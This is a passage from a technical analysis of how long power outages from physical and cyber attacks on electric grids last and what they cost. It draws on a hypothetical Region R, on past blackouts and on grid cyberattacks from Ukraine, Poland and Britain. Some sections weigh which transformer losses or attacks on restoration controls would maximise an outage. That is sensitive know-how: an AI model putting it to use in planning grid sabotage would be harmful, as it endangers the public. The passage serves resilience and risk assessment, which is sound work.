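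| Eight spares also enter service after 30 days, and eight units diverted from other buyers after 120 days | 52 |
| The last four that the region needs also get priority at the factory and arrive after a year | 27 |

The same destruction gives a result almost 40 times larger in the first row than in the last. After 120 days, the region in the last two rows is only 2 GW short, or 4 percent of demand. Households and businesses could probably save that much if the government asked them to, so operators would not have to cut anyone off. The electricity they saved would technically still be unserved energy, but people would choose which uses to give up.

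### Losing the transformers that feed a city

Destroying transformers near customers can do much more harm than destroying the same number at power plants. Eight of Region R's generator transformers connect 4 GW, and losing them leaves 56 GW of generation, still enough for the region's 50 GW of demand. A city of 2 million people in Region R uses 4 GW, has no power plants of its own, and receives its power through eight large transformers that can each carry 0.7 GW. Losing two of those leaves 4.2 GW of capacity, so nobody loses power. Losing all eight blacks out the whole city, and operators can't use rotating outages to give it power part of the time, because none of the region's remaining generation, including 10 GW of spare capacity, can reach it.

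In California, operators could send power around the damaged substation, but in December 2022, attacks on two substations in North Carolina cut off about 45,000 customers. Large cities often have several routes for incoming power, so they are harder to cut off completely.

Even a city that has lost all its main transformers can usually get some power before new ones arrive. The table assumes that operators bring in 1 GW over smaller lines from neighbouring substations after three days, add two temporary transformers after 30 days, and add two spares after 90.

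| Time since the attack | Supply to the city | Share of demand served |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 days | 0 | 0 |
| Days 3 to 30 | 1.0 GW | 25 percent |
| Days 30 to 90 | 2.4 GW | 60 percent |
| After day 90 | 3.8 GW | 95 percent |

If the permanent replacements take 128 weeks, the city loses as much electricity as it would in an 88-day total blackout. Treating the whole delivery time as a blackout would give 896 days. The early weeks would still be terrible, because the city would have only a quarter of its normal supply and would have to reserve it for hospitals, water pumps and other essentials. A city with no alternative lines or suitable spares would fare far worse.

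### Checking an estimate of months

An estimate of how many transformers are destroyed needs stated assumptions about whether hackers, saboteurs or both do the damage, how many of their attempts succeed, and how many of the damaged transformers are beyond repair.

How to count the loss depends on where those transformers are. If they connect power plants, an analyst should subtract the lost generation from what was available and compare the rest with demand hour by hour. If they supply a city, the analyst should compare local demand with the power that can still get in. National totals don't help with a city, since a country can have plenty of generation and still be unable to supply one city.

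An estimate should then include how many spares fit those sites, who owns them and how quickly they could be moved and installed. If the attack destroys hundreds of transformers, assuming no spares may be nearly accurate, because the first few dozen replacements could use up the stock.

Finally, the estimate should show how many customers have power at each stage of the repairs. If it gives only a date for full recovery, a reader cannot tell whether a region would go two years without power, or one week without power followed by two years of occasional cuts.

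## Estimating how long restoration takes

If an attack leaves the grid's equipment intact, the length of the outage depends mainly on how fast operators can restart the grid. Most power plants can't restart at first because their pumps, fans and controls run on electricity from the grid. Operators have to begin with the few generators that can start without outside power, a process called a black start.

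### Restarting a dead grid

Operators begin by finding out what still works. They call power plants and neighbouring grids, send crews to important substations, and agree on a plan with the coordinator for their region. Failed phone networks and jammed roads can delay this. FERC (2017) studied restoration plans at eight grid operators, one of which had arranged for helicopters in case its crews could not travel by road. The National Research Council warned that after an attack, police might also keep repair crews away from a crime scene.

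Plant staff then start the black-start units, often hydroelectric plants or gas turbines that a small diesel generator can get running. These units need fuel, and in winter they must not freeze while idle.

Operators then have to carry power from each black-start unit to a larger plant. Engineers call the route a cranking path and the first plant on it the next-start unit. Crews have to operate circuit breakers along the way, and the breakers and relays depend on batteries in the substations. At the operators FERC studied, these batteries typically last at least eight hours. If power doesn't reach a substation before its batteries run out, someone has to bring a generator and fuel for it. One operator pointed out that the fuel trucks might be stuck in a garage because its doors need electricity to open.

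Once a larger plant is running, operators connect customers in small blocks, because a small grid has little inertia. In Region R, connecting 50 MW of demand to the whole grid makes the frequency fall at about 0.006 Hz per second. Connecting the same block to an island with 1 GW of plants running, and proportionally less rotating energy, makes the frequency fall at 0.31 Hz per second, fifty times as fast.

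A block can also draw much more power than it did before the blackout. If 1,000 electric heaters each normally run half the time, about 500 are on at any moment. After a long outage every house is cold, so all 1,000 come on together and demand doubles. Engineers call this cold-load pick-up. An operator who overlooks it may black out the island again.

Restoration plans usually involve building several islands at once and joining them later. Before connecting two islands, specialists have to match their frequencies, voltages and phase angles. Few people are trained to do this, so the last stage can depend on getting them to the right substations.

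### How ready the black-start units are

Official American reviews have become less reassuring over time. FERC and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, found the restoration plans of nine utilities thorough and highly detailed (FERC 2016). In a 2018 review, nine operators told FERC they had enough black-start units, although some units had retired.

Those early reviews covered small groups of volunteers. FERC and NERC staff chose the participants in 2017 and 2018 partly because they considered them competent, so the average operator may be less well prepared.

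The required tests also leave out much of a real restart. A black-start unit passes if it can energise a dead bus, the first connection point outside the generator. It doesn't have to send power down the line and start the next plant. In South Australia's 2016 blackout, a black-start unit failed at that step.

The newest review concentrates on gas-fired units, which had caused most of the trouble in a storm in December 2022. During that storm, more than 150 black-start units in the Eastern Interconnection, with a combined capacity of 19,000 MW, had outages. NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025) gives the results of a survey:

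| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Do the companies have firm contracts for fuel and its delivery? | 42 percent of 79 do not |
| Can the units run on a second fuel? | about half can |
| Do regional coordinators require a minimum of backup fuel? | 3 of 11 do, for 12 to 16 hours |
| Have companies tested starting on the second fuel? | only a small number have |

At least one unit has to start on gas before it can switch to its backup fuel, so the backup would be useless if the gas had already stopped.

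Several companies assumed that gas would keep flowing early in a blackout. NERC and its regional partners found no analysis to support this. It may be true in places. One pipeline company said that 97 percent of its main compressor stations burn gas and have backup power. A blackout would also shut off many customers' heating, which could leave more gas for power plants, but a company without a firm contract has no guarantee of getting that gas.

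### How close Texas came

In February 2021 extreme cold shut down so many power plants in Texas that the state had a severe power shortage and came close to a statewide blackout, which would have required a black start. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, ordered utilities to cut off 20,000 MW of demand at the worst point. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, and at least 210 people died, according to NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas*.

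ERCOT said the grid had been 4 minutes and 37 seconds from collapse. That was the time left before generators' relays could have disconnected them. Generators in Texas must stay connected for at least nine minutes when the frequency falls below 59.4 Hz, and S&P Global (2021) reported that it was below that level for 4 minutes and 23 seconds.

If the time had run out, Texas would have lost about 17,000 MW more, almost a quarter of its record winter demand. That might have blacked out the state. Automatic load shedding was still available, because the frequency had stayed just above 59.3 Hz, where it begins. But in *Response to Post-Hearing Questions*, ERCOT's chief executive, Magness (2021), told Congress it was unclear whether load shedding would have prevented a collapse under such strain.

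Many of the units needed to restart the grid also had problems. Texas had 28 of them, all fueled mainly by gas, and 82 percent had an outage or lost some output during the storm, according to the news article *Texas power grid too reliant on natural gas*. *Texas’ “failsafe” generators failed, risking weeks-long catastrophe* (De Chant, 2021), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported problems at nine of the 13 primary units and six of the 15 backups, or 54 percent overall. The higher figure includes units that kept running at reduced output, which may explain the gap. Both counts cover several days, so they don't show how many units could have started at the moment of a collapse.

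Estimates of how long a statewide blackout would have lasted fell quickly. In February, the Texas Tribune's *Texas was "seconds and minutes" away from catastrophic monthslong blackouts, officials say* (2021) put it at months. In April, Magness told Congress, without giving a calculation, that it would probably have been "several days to several weeks".

ERCOT simulates restarts to check that it has enough black-start units. But FERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023) notes that the simulations assume an uninterrupted supply of gas, which Texas did not have in 2021. ERCOT planned to require 72 hours of backup fuel on site from 2024, with exemptions if too few units could comply. Three days of fuel could be enough even if full recovery takes weeks, because a black-start unit mainly has to last until larger plants are running steadily. If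 that takes more than three days, the unit may have to stop, since several companies said they burn backup fuel faster than trucks can replace it.

### What a cyberattack adds

After a storm, operators can usually trust their screens. Hackers in the control system may have blanked the screens or, worse, made them show false readings. An operator who believes a false reading could reconnect customers to an isolated section of the grid that is already short of power.

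FERC's 2017 study examined how operators would restore power without SCADA, the system they use to monitor and control substations. All eight operators said they could still carry out their restoration plans, though more slowly. Crews would work the switches by hand and phone in voltage readings, while plant staff would watch the frequency. Some operators would track progress with coloured pins on a paper map. Black-start units don't need SCADA to start.

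This is good evidence that a restart can still be possible without the control system. It is weaker evidence about how long a restart would take, because the operators were describing their plans and had not restarted a dead grid this way. They expected full restoration to take more than a day even with SCADA. The study also assumed that everyone knew the system was unavailable, but false data can do harm before anyone suspects it.

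Manual work takes many more people. Crews at the operators FERC studied typically work 12-hour shifts, so staffing a substation day and night takes at least two crews. Crews rely heavily on phones and radios, which might fail in a long blackout. Satellite phones help, but some operators worried that too many people would be using them at once.

Technicians also have to find and remove whatever the attackers left behind. How much this delays restoration depends on whether operators wait for it. Suppose Region R has 500 substations and enough technicians to clean 100 a day. If no substation can reconnect its customers until it is clean, the work takes five days and adds 2.5 outage-days. If operators wait only for the 60 substations on the main restoration paths and run the rest by hand, the delay is about 14 hours.

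Attackers could also target the equipment used to restore power. Each island needs one generator that holds the frequency steady while others share the load. If attackers disabled its digital controls, the operators in FERC's study would use another generator or another island. That should work if the attack affects one plant, but not if all the suitable generators share the same flaw. Finding a substitute may also be slow. In the 2023 Texas review, one company told FERC that nobody had a verified list of generators that could do this job.

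If the operators in the 2017 study didn't know whether they had dealt with the cause of the first blackout, they might keep the islands separate for longer, so that a second attack would be less likely to take down everything at once. This is a sensible precaution, but it delays recovery wherever one island needs power from another.

Utilities have thought about losing both their main and backup control systems. NATF's *Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System* (2017), an industry group's guide, describes a "spare tire" approach meant to keep the grid going until the proper system is back.

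Undamaged neighbouring grids can help even more, because they can supply power without a black start. One Texas generating company told FERC that it could start its black-start unit with electricity from an adjacent interconnection. Another company restored power to customers after a hurricane by temporarily moving blocks of demand between its grid and a neighbour's. The neighbour must still have power, so this help would be unavailable if a common-mode failure blacked out several grids.

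### Turning the steps into a curve

A restoration curve shows the share of demand served, s(t), at each time t after the blackout begins. Outage-days are the area above it:

outage-days = ∫ (1 − s(t)) dt

If supply returns in a straight line over T days, the area is a triangle of size T ÷ 2. Curves with other shapes can end on the same day but have very different areas. The table gives energy in terawatt-hours (1 TWh is 1,000 GWh).

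| Recovery in Region R | Last customer reconnected | Outage-days | Unserved energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | day 2 | 1 | 1.2 TWh |
| Straight line | day 14 | 7 | 8.4 TWh |
| 90 percent back by day 3, the rest by day 14 | day 14 | 2.2 | 2.6 TWh |
| Nothing for 5 days, then a straight line | day 14 | 9.5 | 11.4 TWh |

The last three rows all end on day 14, but their unserved energy differs by a factor of more than four.

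A simulation can produce a curve from the steps of a black start. Suppose everyone in Region R is without power for six hours while operators assess the damage and start the first plants. They then connect 1 GW of demand, and every 15 minutes they add a block equal to 5 percent of the demand already connected. If cold equipment draws twice its normal power, the operators have to halve the blocks. This model ignores plant start-up times and assumes that all islands grow at the same pace.

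| Restart in Region R | Time to full supply | Outage-days |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks of 5 percent | 26 hours | 0.88 |
| Blocks of 2.5 percent, because of cold equipment | 46 hours | 1.49 |
| The same, but a neighbour lets operators begin with 5 GW | 30 hours | 0.85 |
| The same as the second row, but manual work doubles the time per block | 86 hours | 2.73 |
| The same as the second row, but a second strike blacks out the region just as it recovers | 92 hours | 2.98 |

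Restoration in the second row takes just under two days, but the total is much higher than the 0.95 outage-days that a straight line over the same period would give, because each block is a percentage of what is already running and so most customers return near the end. Repairs after a storm often produce the opposite curve, as crews first fix the faults that affect the most people and leave many small ones for later. A straight line could therefore underestimate outage-days for a black start and overestimate them for storm damage.

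The same figures can help operators decide when to keep islands apart. Suppose Region R's eastern half is 6 GW short without power from the west. Keeping the halves separate for a day then adds 0.12 outage-days. If separation would limit a second blackout to half the region, it avoids about 0.75 outage-days when that blackout happens. Separation therefore reduces the expected outage if the chance of a second strike that day is above roughly 16 percent.

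If equipment is destroyed, restoration can stay below 100 percent until replacements arrive. The National Academies note that NERC uses the term "severe event" for an emergency so catastrophic that complete restoration is not possible.

### Where published durations come from

Many published durations are assumptions or expert judgements rather than results of a simulated restart. Magness gave Congress a range but no curve, and the operators in FERC's 2017 study gave only a minimum. The 18-month estimate in the 2013 FERC memo depended on assumptions about transformers. Salmeron and colleagues chose the repair times and left out the black start.

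ERCOT's planning software comes closer, since it simulates how the grid would return to peak demand and what equipment that would require. FERC's description of the software covers whether ERCOT has enough black-start units, but it doesn't include a curve of power restored over time that the public could check. The recoveries from the 2003 and 2025 blackouts provide real curves, though neither blackout began with hackers in the control system.

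An assumed recovery curve can still be useful if its author states the shape and tries several lengths. A range of recovery times without a shape leaves the size of the outage very uncertain. If "several days to several weeks" means 3 to 21 days, straight-line recoveries in Region R would produce between 1.5 and 10.5 outage-days.

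## Checking an estimate against past blackouts and cyberattacks

Past blackouts can be used to check recovery times that would otherwise be assumptions. The first four events in this table were cascading failures that left nearly all equipment intact. The last two began with wrecked lines or cables.

| Event | Cause | People affected | Power lost | Half restored | Nearly all restored | Equipment destroyed |
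|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northeastern US and Ontario, 2003 | lines touched trees while alarm software was down | 50 million | 61.8 GW | within a day | about 2 days, 4 in places | very little |
| US Southwest and Baja California, 2011 | loss of one major line | about 6 million (2.7 million customers) | 7.8 GW | under 12 hours | 12 hours | very little |
| India, 31 July 2012 | overloaded links between regions | over 600 million | 48 GW | under 8 hours | about 8 hours | very little |
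| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | runaway voltage | over 50 million | 31.5 GW | about 11 hours in Spain | 12 hours in Portugal, 16 in Spain | very little |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | Hurricane Maria | 3.3 million | up to 3 GW | about 3 months | 6 to 7 months, 11 for the last homes | lines and poles across the island |
| Central Auckland, 1998 | failure of four supply cables | several thousand residents, about 70,000 workers | under 0.2 GW | partial supply came and went | 5 weeks | the four cables |

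The cascading outages covered wide areas but were short, while outages with heavy destruction lasted longer and were confined to the damaged areas. India's figure overstates how many people lost power, because it counts everyone living in the affected area, including many who had no electricity supply.

In the Southwest blackout, the cascade took 11 minutes. Operators reconnected every customer within 12 hours, but one utility needed 87 hours to restore all the generation it had lost. No affected company needed a black start, because each could draw power from its own surviving plants or a neighbour's.

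The 2003 blackout shows what can happen when operators cannot see the state of their grid. A software fault silenced the alarms at an Ohio utility, so its operators did not realise they were losing lines. Hackers who blanked the screens would put operators in a similar position.

### A collapse that frequency models would miss

Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the final report by a panel of European grid operators and regulators, describes three large losses of generation within 20 seconds, of 355 MW, 727 MW and 928 MW. Four seconds after the last one, the lines to France and Morocco had also disconnected. The trade outlet Digital Substation, citing the final report, gives the total loss as 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal.

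The three losses add up to about 2 GW, or 6.4 percent of the demand lost in the blackout. The same share of Region R's demand is 3.2 GW. Region R's fast reserve covers 3 GW of that, so a calculation based on frequency alone gives an estimate of about 100,000 people cut off by load shedding, whereas in Iberia everyone lost power.

The frequency calculation fails here because the blackout began with a voltage problem. Many Spanish generators were absorbing reactive power, which helps to hold the voltage down. When high voltage made some of them disconnect, the voltage rose further without them, and more generators disconnected. Automatic load shedding started, but it is designed for a shortage of power, and cutting off customers tends to push the voltage up. Spain also had shunt reactors, which lower the voltage, but only about 58 percent of their capacity was connected, and operators did not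 have time to switch in the rest by hand.

Most searches for a worst case use DC power-flow models, which leave out voltage. These models therefore could not have produced this blackout from these causes, no matter how many combinations of failures the search included.

According to Power Peak Digest, some early black-start attempts failed and certain lines kept tripping, but Spain had eight islands running within three hours. Portugal had fully restored its transmission system by 00:22, and Spain by 04:00. At about 11 p.m., roughly two thirds of the way through the recovery, Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, said that nearly half of the supply was back. Supply therefore returned later than it would have at a constant rate, though not as late as in the simple black-start model of Region R.

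Based on the Iberian blackout, Ortega Romero and Zografopoulos assumed that the 7,600 MW lost in their simulated attack would return in a straight line over 18 hours, leaving 68,400 MWh of demand unserved. If power instead returned along a curve shaped like Spain's, that total would be nearly a fifth higher. The larger uncertainty is whether operators could restore power that quickly with hackers in their control systems. The Iberian recovery can't resolve this because the causes ENTSO-E identified do not include a cyberattack.

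### Long outages after heavy damage

Hurricane Maria wrecked power lines across Puerto Rico in September 2017. Much of the island's generation was on the south coast and most of its demand was in the north, so plants that could still run couldn't deliver power to their customers. If supply returned steadily between the dates in the table, the island lost roughly 100 outage-days, compared with about 0.4 in Spain. That is around 5,000 GWh of lost supply, compared with 230 GWh in Spain, even though Puerto Rico's demand was only about a tenth of Spain's.

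This outage lasted so long because crews had to rebuild thousands of sites on an island with damaged roads and ports. The poles and wire they needed are mass-produced, and waiting for custom-built transformers added little to the delay. An attack that broke a great many ordinary components could in principle cause a similar delay, but hackers would find that hard because they can't knock down poles through a control network.

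Auckland's blackout in early 1998 is a small example of a city cut off from a grid that had plenty of power. Four cables supplied most of the city centre, and all of them failed within about a month. The rest of New Zealand kept its electricity. Businesses ran on generators or moved out, and the utility built a temporary overhead line to restore supply.

### Exceptions, and attacks that combine the two

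Six chosen cases can only illustrate a pattern, and there are exceptions. An outage from a cascade can last longer than a day or two without much destruction if the restart fails or the surviving plants cannot meet demand. In March 2019, nearly all of Venezuela lost power, and parts of the country waited about a week for it to return because the grid was in poor condition and collapsed again during attempts to restart it. The government blamed a cyberattack, but outside engineers mostly pointed to neglected maintenance. India's grid collapsed on two consecutive days in 2012, and the second collapse was larger. After the 2003 blackout, Ontario asked customers to save power for more than a week because its nuclear reactors were slow to return.

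A cause that affects a whole grid at once does not necessarily make the outage long. The National Research Council lists a 1989 blackout in Quebec that began when a solar storm drove currents through the transmission system. The utility restored power to most customers in about nine hours.

A sustained military campaign caused outages in Ukraine that were both wide and long. On 23 November 2022, Russian missiles hit a grid damaged by weeks of earlier strikes, and most of the country's customers lost power. Operators reconnected the main grid within days, but rotating cuts continued for months. This short blackout followed by a long shortage is the same pattern as the 112 outage-day example in Region R.

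The outage in Caracas on 3 January 2026, during the American operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, may also have combined hacking with physical attack. President Trump credited "a certain expertise", and many reports called the outage a cyberattack. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* (2026) describes photographs and videos of heavy damage at three or more substations. Experts who reviewed the material thought this damage could explain the outages by itself. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan systems engineer, said few areas lost power, some for minutes and others for a couple of hours.

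Retired Rear Admiral Mark Montgomery told CyberScoop that hacking and missiles could work together, with hacking giving a temporary advantage and missiles doing the lasting damage. In such an attack, hackers could widen the blackout and slow the restart, but the extent of any months-long outage would still depend on how much equipment the physical attack destroyed.

### Cyberattacks that reached grid controls

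No publicly confirmed cyberattack has blacked out a large transmission grid. These are the main cases in which hackers reached the controls of power equipment:

| Attack | Sites reached | Customers cut off | Duration | What limited the outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | 3 distribution companies, over 50 substations | about 225,000 | 1 to 6 hours | equipment still worked and crews could operate it by hand |
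| Ukraine, December 2016 | 1 transmission substation | part of Kyiv, about a fifth of the city's demand | about an hour | one site, which crews restored by hand |
| Ukraine, October 2022 | 1 substation known | no public count | less than a day | few sites |
| Poland, December 2025 | at least 30 wind and solar farms, 2 heat and power plants | none | one turbine stopped briefly | farms kept generating, and security software blocked the attack at the larger plant |
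| Britain, July 2026 | 1 small power plant | none reported | plant offline for 4 days | the grid did not depend on the plant |

The first reports of the 2015 attack understated it. SANS, a security training company, and E-ISAC, the electricity industry's information-sharing centre, describe an early account in which 30 substations were disconnected for three hours and about 80,000 customers were affected. The attackers turned out to have hit three companies. CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), from an American programme on the security of industrial controls, counts over 50 substations. The lecture series OT Security Notes (2026) gives the length of the outages as one to six hours. Preparations had begun as early as May 2014, so an outage of a few hours took about 19 months of work.

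The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid stayed at the distribution level, where outages seldom spread. The 2016 attack reached the transmission system but affected only one site. Joe Slowik, an analyst at the security company Dragos, later argued that the 2016 attackers had also tried to damage equipment while crews were restoring power, but failed. If he is right, the outage was short partly because of luck.

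In October 2022, the Russian-linked group Sandworm probably tripped a Ukrainian substation's circuit breakers during a wave of missile strikes, according to *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023). The intruders had had access for about four months. SC Magazine's *Ukraine's power grid targeted by Sandworm hackers last year* reports that the outage lasted less than a day and that an analyst thought its purpose was psychological.

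The attackers in Poland reached more generating sites than those in any other case in the table, and they automated at least part of the attack. They damaged the devices that link the farms to the distribution companies, so operators lost remote control, but electricity kept flowing. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's national cyber response team, says that the attackers had enough access to threaten the farms' output, but that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. This is a useful check on the simulation by Ortega Romero and Zografopoulos, in which the grid went down after losing six solar plants that supplied about 15 percent of its demand.

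Months later, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed another target, a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. The attackers shut down its steam turbine and water treatment, but staff responded quickly and nobody lost heating. The delay in disclosure suggests that the public record of recent attacks may be incomplete.

The clearest case from 2026 is the four-day shutdown of a British power plant. *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government confirmed the incident and said there was never a risk to the wider energy system. The Telegraph blamed hackers affiliated with Iran, but the government has not formally attributed the attack. The plant was reportedly a "peaker", which runs for short periods when demand is high. Four days is a long time for a cyberattack to keep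 a plant offline, and a shutdown that long would matter much more if it hit many large plants at once.

### What the sizes of past blackouts imply

The National Research Council plotted 533 disturbances on the American grid from 1984 to 2000. Of these, 324 cut off at least 1 MW, an average of one every 19 days, and 46 cut off at least 1,000 MW, or about three a year. Large blackouts were more common than an exponential curve would predict.

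On an exponential curve, each additional 1,000 MW divides the number of blackouts by the same factor. On a power-law curve, the number falls by the same factor each time the size doubles:

blackouts larger than x = blackouts larger than x₀ × (x₀ ÷ x)ᵅ

A smaller exponent α gives a heavier tail. The table extends the two counts above to larger blackouts. The exponential curve passes through both counts. The power laws start from the 46 blackouts of at least 1,000 MW, and their two exponents are illustrative.

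| Curve | A loss of 10 GW or more | A loss of 60 GW or more |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | once in 16 million years | effectively never |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | once in 12 years | once in 170 years |
| Power law, α = 1 | once in 4 years | once in 22 years |

The 2003 blackout, at 61.8 GW including the Canadian share, came three years after this record ended. That is enough to rule out the exponential. Choosing between the power laws is much harder because there are so few very large blackouts. The choice changes the expected wait for a 60 GW loss by a factor of almost eight.

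With α = 1, blackouts between 10 and 100 GW add up to as much lost power as those between 1 and 10 GW, even though they are a tenth as frequent. An average taken over a few decades without a very large blackout will therefore probably be too low. A power law has no upper limit, but a grid cannot lose more than its total demand, so the curve must fall below the power law at some size, and the data do not show where. The power law also covers only the megawatts lost, not how long the outage lasts.

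These statistics describe mostly accidents. The National Research Council attributed only about 3 percent of major disturbances in those years to sabotage, and none of them was an attempt to find and cause the worst possible failure. Like a set of random simulations, the historical record can easily miss a rare, disastrous combination of failures that a capable attacker would choose. The database of past outages used in Lloyd's *Business Blackout* has the same limitation.

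The record of cyberattacks is even shorter. If attacks larger than Ukraine's in 2015 happened at a steady average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in the following 11 years would be e^(−11r), or about 6 percent when r is 0.25. That is above the usual 5 percent cutoff, so the record cannot rule out an average of one larger attack every four years. It also places no limit on how large such an attack would be.

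### How much weight to give the record

The record of past outages may understate the risk because it counts attacks that nearly succeeded as zero. In April 2022, Ukrainian officials said they had stopped an attack on the grid that could have cut off about two million people, roughly four times as many as in 2015. Some governments may also have access that they are saving for a war, so their restraint so far is poor evidence of what they could do.

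Accidents can be unprecedented too. ENTSO-E calls the Iberian collapse the first of its kind, so a study of every European blackout up to 2024 would have found none caused by runaway voltage. Accidents can also exceed earlier ones in size, as in India, where a larger blackout followed the first within a day.

The opposing argument is that modelers still have to explain why their results differ from what has happened on real grids. If they estimate that a cascading blackout would last a month without destroying any equipment, they should say what would make the restart so much slower than in 2003, 2012 or 2025. Compromised controls, failed communications or a lack of fuel could all be good reasons, as long as the modelers estimate the delay each would add. Past blackouts are more useful for judging restart times than for choosing the initial failures, because a power plant that has shut down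 needs the same outside power to restart whether an accident or a hacker stopped it.

The British estimate of up to seven days is about ten times as long as Spain took to recover from a total blackout of a somewhat smaller grid. Britain could be expected to recover more slowly, because only direct-current cables connect it to its neighbours and a cyberattack could leave operators unsure which systems to trust. Seven days therefore looks plausible as a bad case, though it is well beyond the usual recovery time after a cascading failure.

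The 18-month American blackout has no such precedent. In Puerto Rico, where a hurricane had wrecked lines across the entire grid, half of the customers had power again after about three months, and the last homes got it back after 11 months. For a whole country to go without power for 18 months, the damage would have to affect a larger share of the grid and be much harder to work around.

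## Putting a cost on the outage

The simplest way to estimate the cost is to multiply unserved energy by the value of lost load, which is the estimated economic loss for each kilowatt-hour not supplied. That value is usually far above the price of electricity. For example, a shop that loses power for an afternoon loses sales worth much more than the few dollars of electricity it would have used.

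### Where the value of lost load comes from

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, runs the main American survey. Larsen (2025), in *ICE Calculator 2.0*, describes how it works. Researchers ask households whether they would pay a given price for a backup service during an interruption. They ask businesses for their direct costs:

cost = value of lost production + costs caused by the interruption − savings

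Suppose an outage stops $100,000 of production at a factory, which makes up $60,000 of it the following weekend. Overtime and restarting cost $15,000, and the factory saves $10,000 on materials and fuel. The loss is $40,000 in production that was never made up, plus $15,000, minus $10,000, or $45,000. If the factory would have used 5,000 kWh during the outage, the loss is $9 per kWh.

Without a survey, an analyst can estimate the value of a lost kilowatt-hour by dividing a region's economic output by the electricity its businesses use. For a state that produces $400 billion a year with 80 TWh, the estimate is $5 per kWh. Berkeley Lab notes that this ratio varies widely across the United States. The method assumes that output stops when the power does and is never made up later. It also values a lost kilowatt-hour the same in the first hour of an outage as in the hundredth, and leaves out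 the inconvenience to households.

The latest American survey averages, in 2025 dollars, come from Larsen, Carney and Eto (2026), in *ICE Calculator 2*:

| Length of interruption | Households, per kWh | Businesses and other organisations, per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | $20.59 | $358 |
| 2 hours | $5.03 | $100 |
| 8 hours | $3.07 | $52 |
| 24 hours | $2.18 | $31 |

The cost per kWh falls as an outage lengthens because some costs, such as restarting a production line, arise only once. Each figure is an average over the whole interruption, so the later hours cost less per kWh than the average. For businesses, hours 9 to 24 cost about $21 per kWh.

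Costs differ even more between sectors. The appendix to *Business Blackout* uses values from an Austrian survey of 267 business sites because Lloyd's found no similarly detailed breakdown for the United States.

| Sector | 4-hour outage, per kWh | 48-hour outage, per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | $96.58 | $40.75 |
| Wholesale and retail trade | $80.98 | $37.08 |
| Manufacturing | $7.99 | $3.14 |
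| Water supply and waste management | $1.83 | $0.66 |
| Households | $1.70 | $2.21 |

Construction ranks first largely because it uses very little electricity for each dollar of output, so a high value doesn't mean that a sector is vital.

All the 48-hour values average about $6 per kWh when weighted by each sector's electricity use in the north-eastern United States. The American 24-hour values average about $21 with the same split between households and other users. Region R's value of $10 lies between the two. At $10 per kWh, an outage with a straight-line recovery over two days costs $12 billion, and one with a straight-line recovery over 14 days costs $84 billion.

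### Why surveys stop after a day or two

The American calculator covers interruptions of up to 24 hours. The surveys behind it included a question about three-day interruptions, but Larsen reports that the team did not use the answers to update the calculator. Lloyd's found few estimates for interruptions longer than 48 hours.

People can describe what an afternoon without power costs them, but few have been through two weeks without it. Businesses also cannot easily judge how a wide outage would affect their suppliers and customers, according to *Estimating the Economic Impacts of Power Interruptions* (Larsen, 2023). The plans that households and businesses report may also depend on the outage being small. Most households in the 2026 survey said they would move out temporarily if the power stayed off for more than a day, and businesses in an earlier Chicago-area survey expected to rent generators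 or move their operations. Those plans could fail if the whole region lost power and everyone wanted the same generators.

A constant value per kWh can therefore make the estimate too high or too low. If Region R's 14-day recovery costs $10 per kWh for the first two days and $5 after that, because businesses adapt, the total falls from $84 billion to $53 billion. If the value instead doubles to $20 after the first week, as food runs short and firms go bankrupt, the total rises to $105 billion.

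Lloyd's applied its 48-hour values to an outage lasting weeks and called this a worst case because it expected the values to keep falling. That expectation is reasonable for most of the businesses in its table, but less convincing for households, whose value rose between four and 48 hours.

### Input-output models

The value of lost load covers customers who lose power. An input-output model adds the businesses that trade with them. It starts from the fact that each sector sells some of its output to other sectors and the rest to final buyers, such as households:

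x = Ax + F, so x = (I − A)⁻¹F

Here x lists each sector's output, F lists final demand, and each entry in A gives the inputs that one sector buys from another per dollar of its own output. I is the identity matrix.

Take an economy with two sectors, power and industry. Power companies buy 20 cents of industrial goods for each dollar of electricity they produce, and industry buys 10 cents of electricity for each dollar of goods. If an outage cuts households' purchases of electricity by $98 million, the changes in output have to satisfy

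power = 98 + 0.1 × industry, and industry = 0.2 × power.

Power output falls by $100 million and industrial output by $20 million, a total of $120 million.

This calculation treats the outage as if households had decided to buy less electricity. It counts the orders that industry loses from power companies, but not the production lost at factories that have no power. A downstream version, the Ghosh model, follows the effects from suppliers to their customers, but its estimate of the loss still depends on spending on electricity.

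The inoperability version measures the share of normal output that each sector can't produce:

q = A\*q + c\*, so q = (I − A\*)⁻¹c\*

The vector c\* is the direct disruption as a share of each sector's output, and A\* is A rescaled to match, so the equation is the same as before but in percentages. If power normally produces $1 billion and industry $5 billion, the same shock makes c\* 9.8 percent for power and zero for industry. Power then loses 10 percent of its output and industry 0.4 percent, which again comes to $100 million and $20 million. The estimate depends on how the analyst sets c\*, which can include factories that the outage shuts directly.

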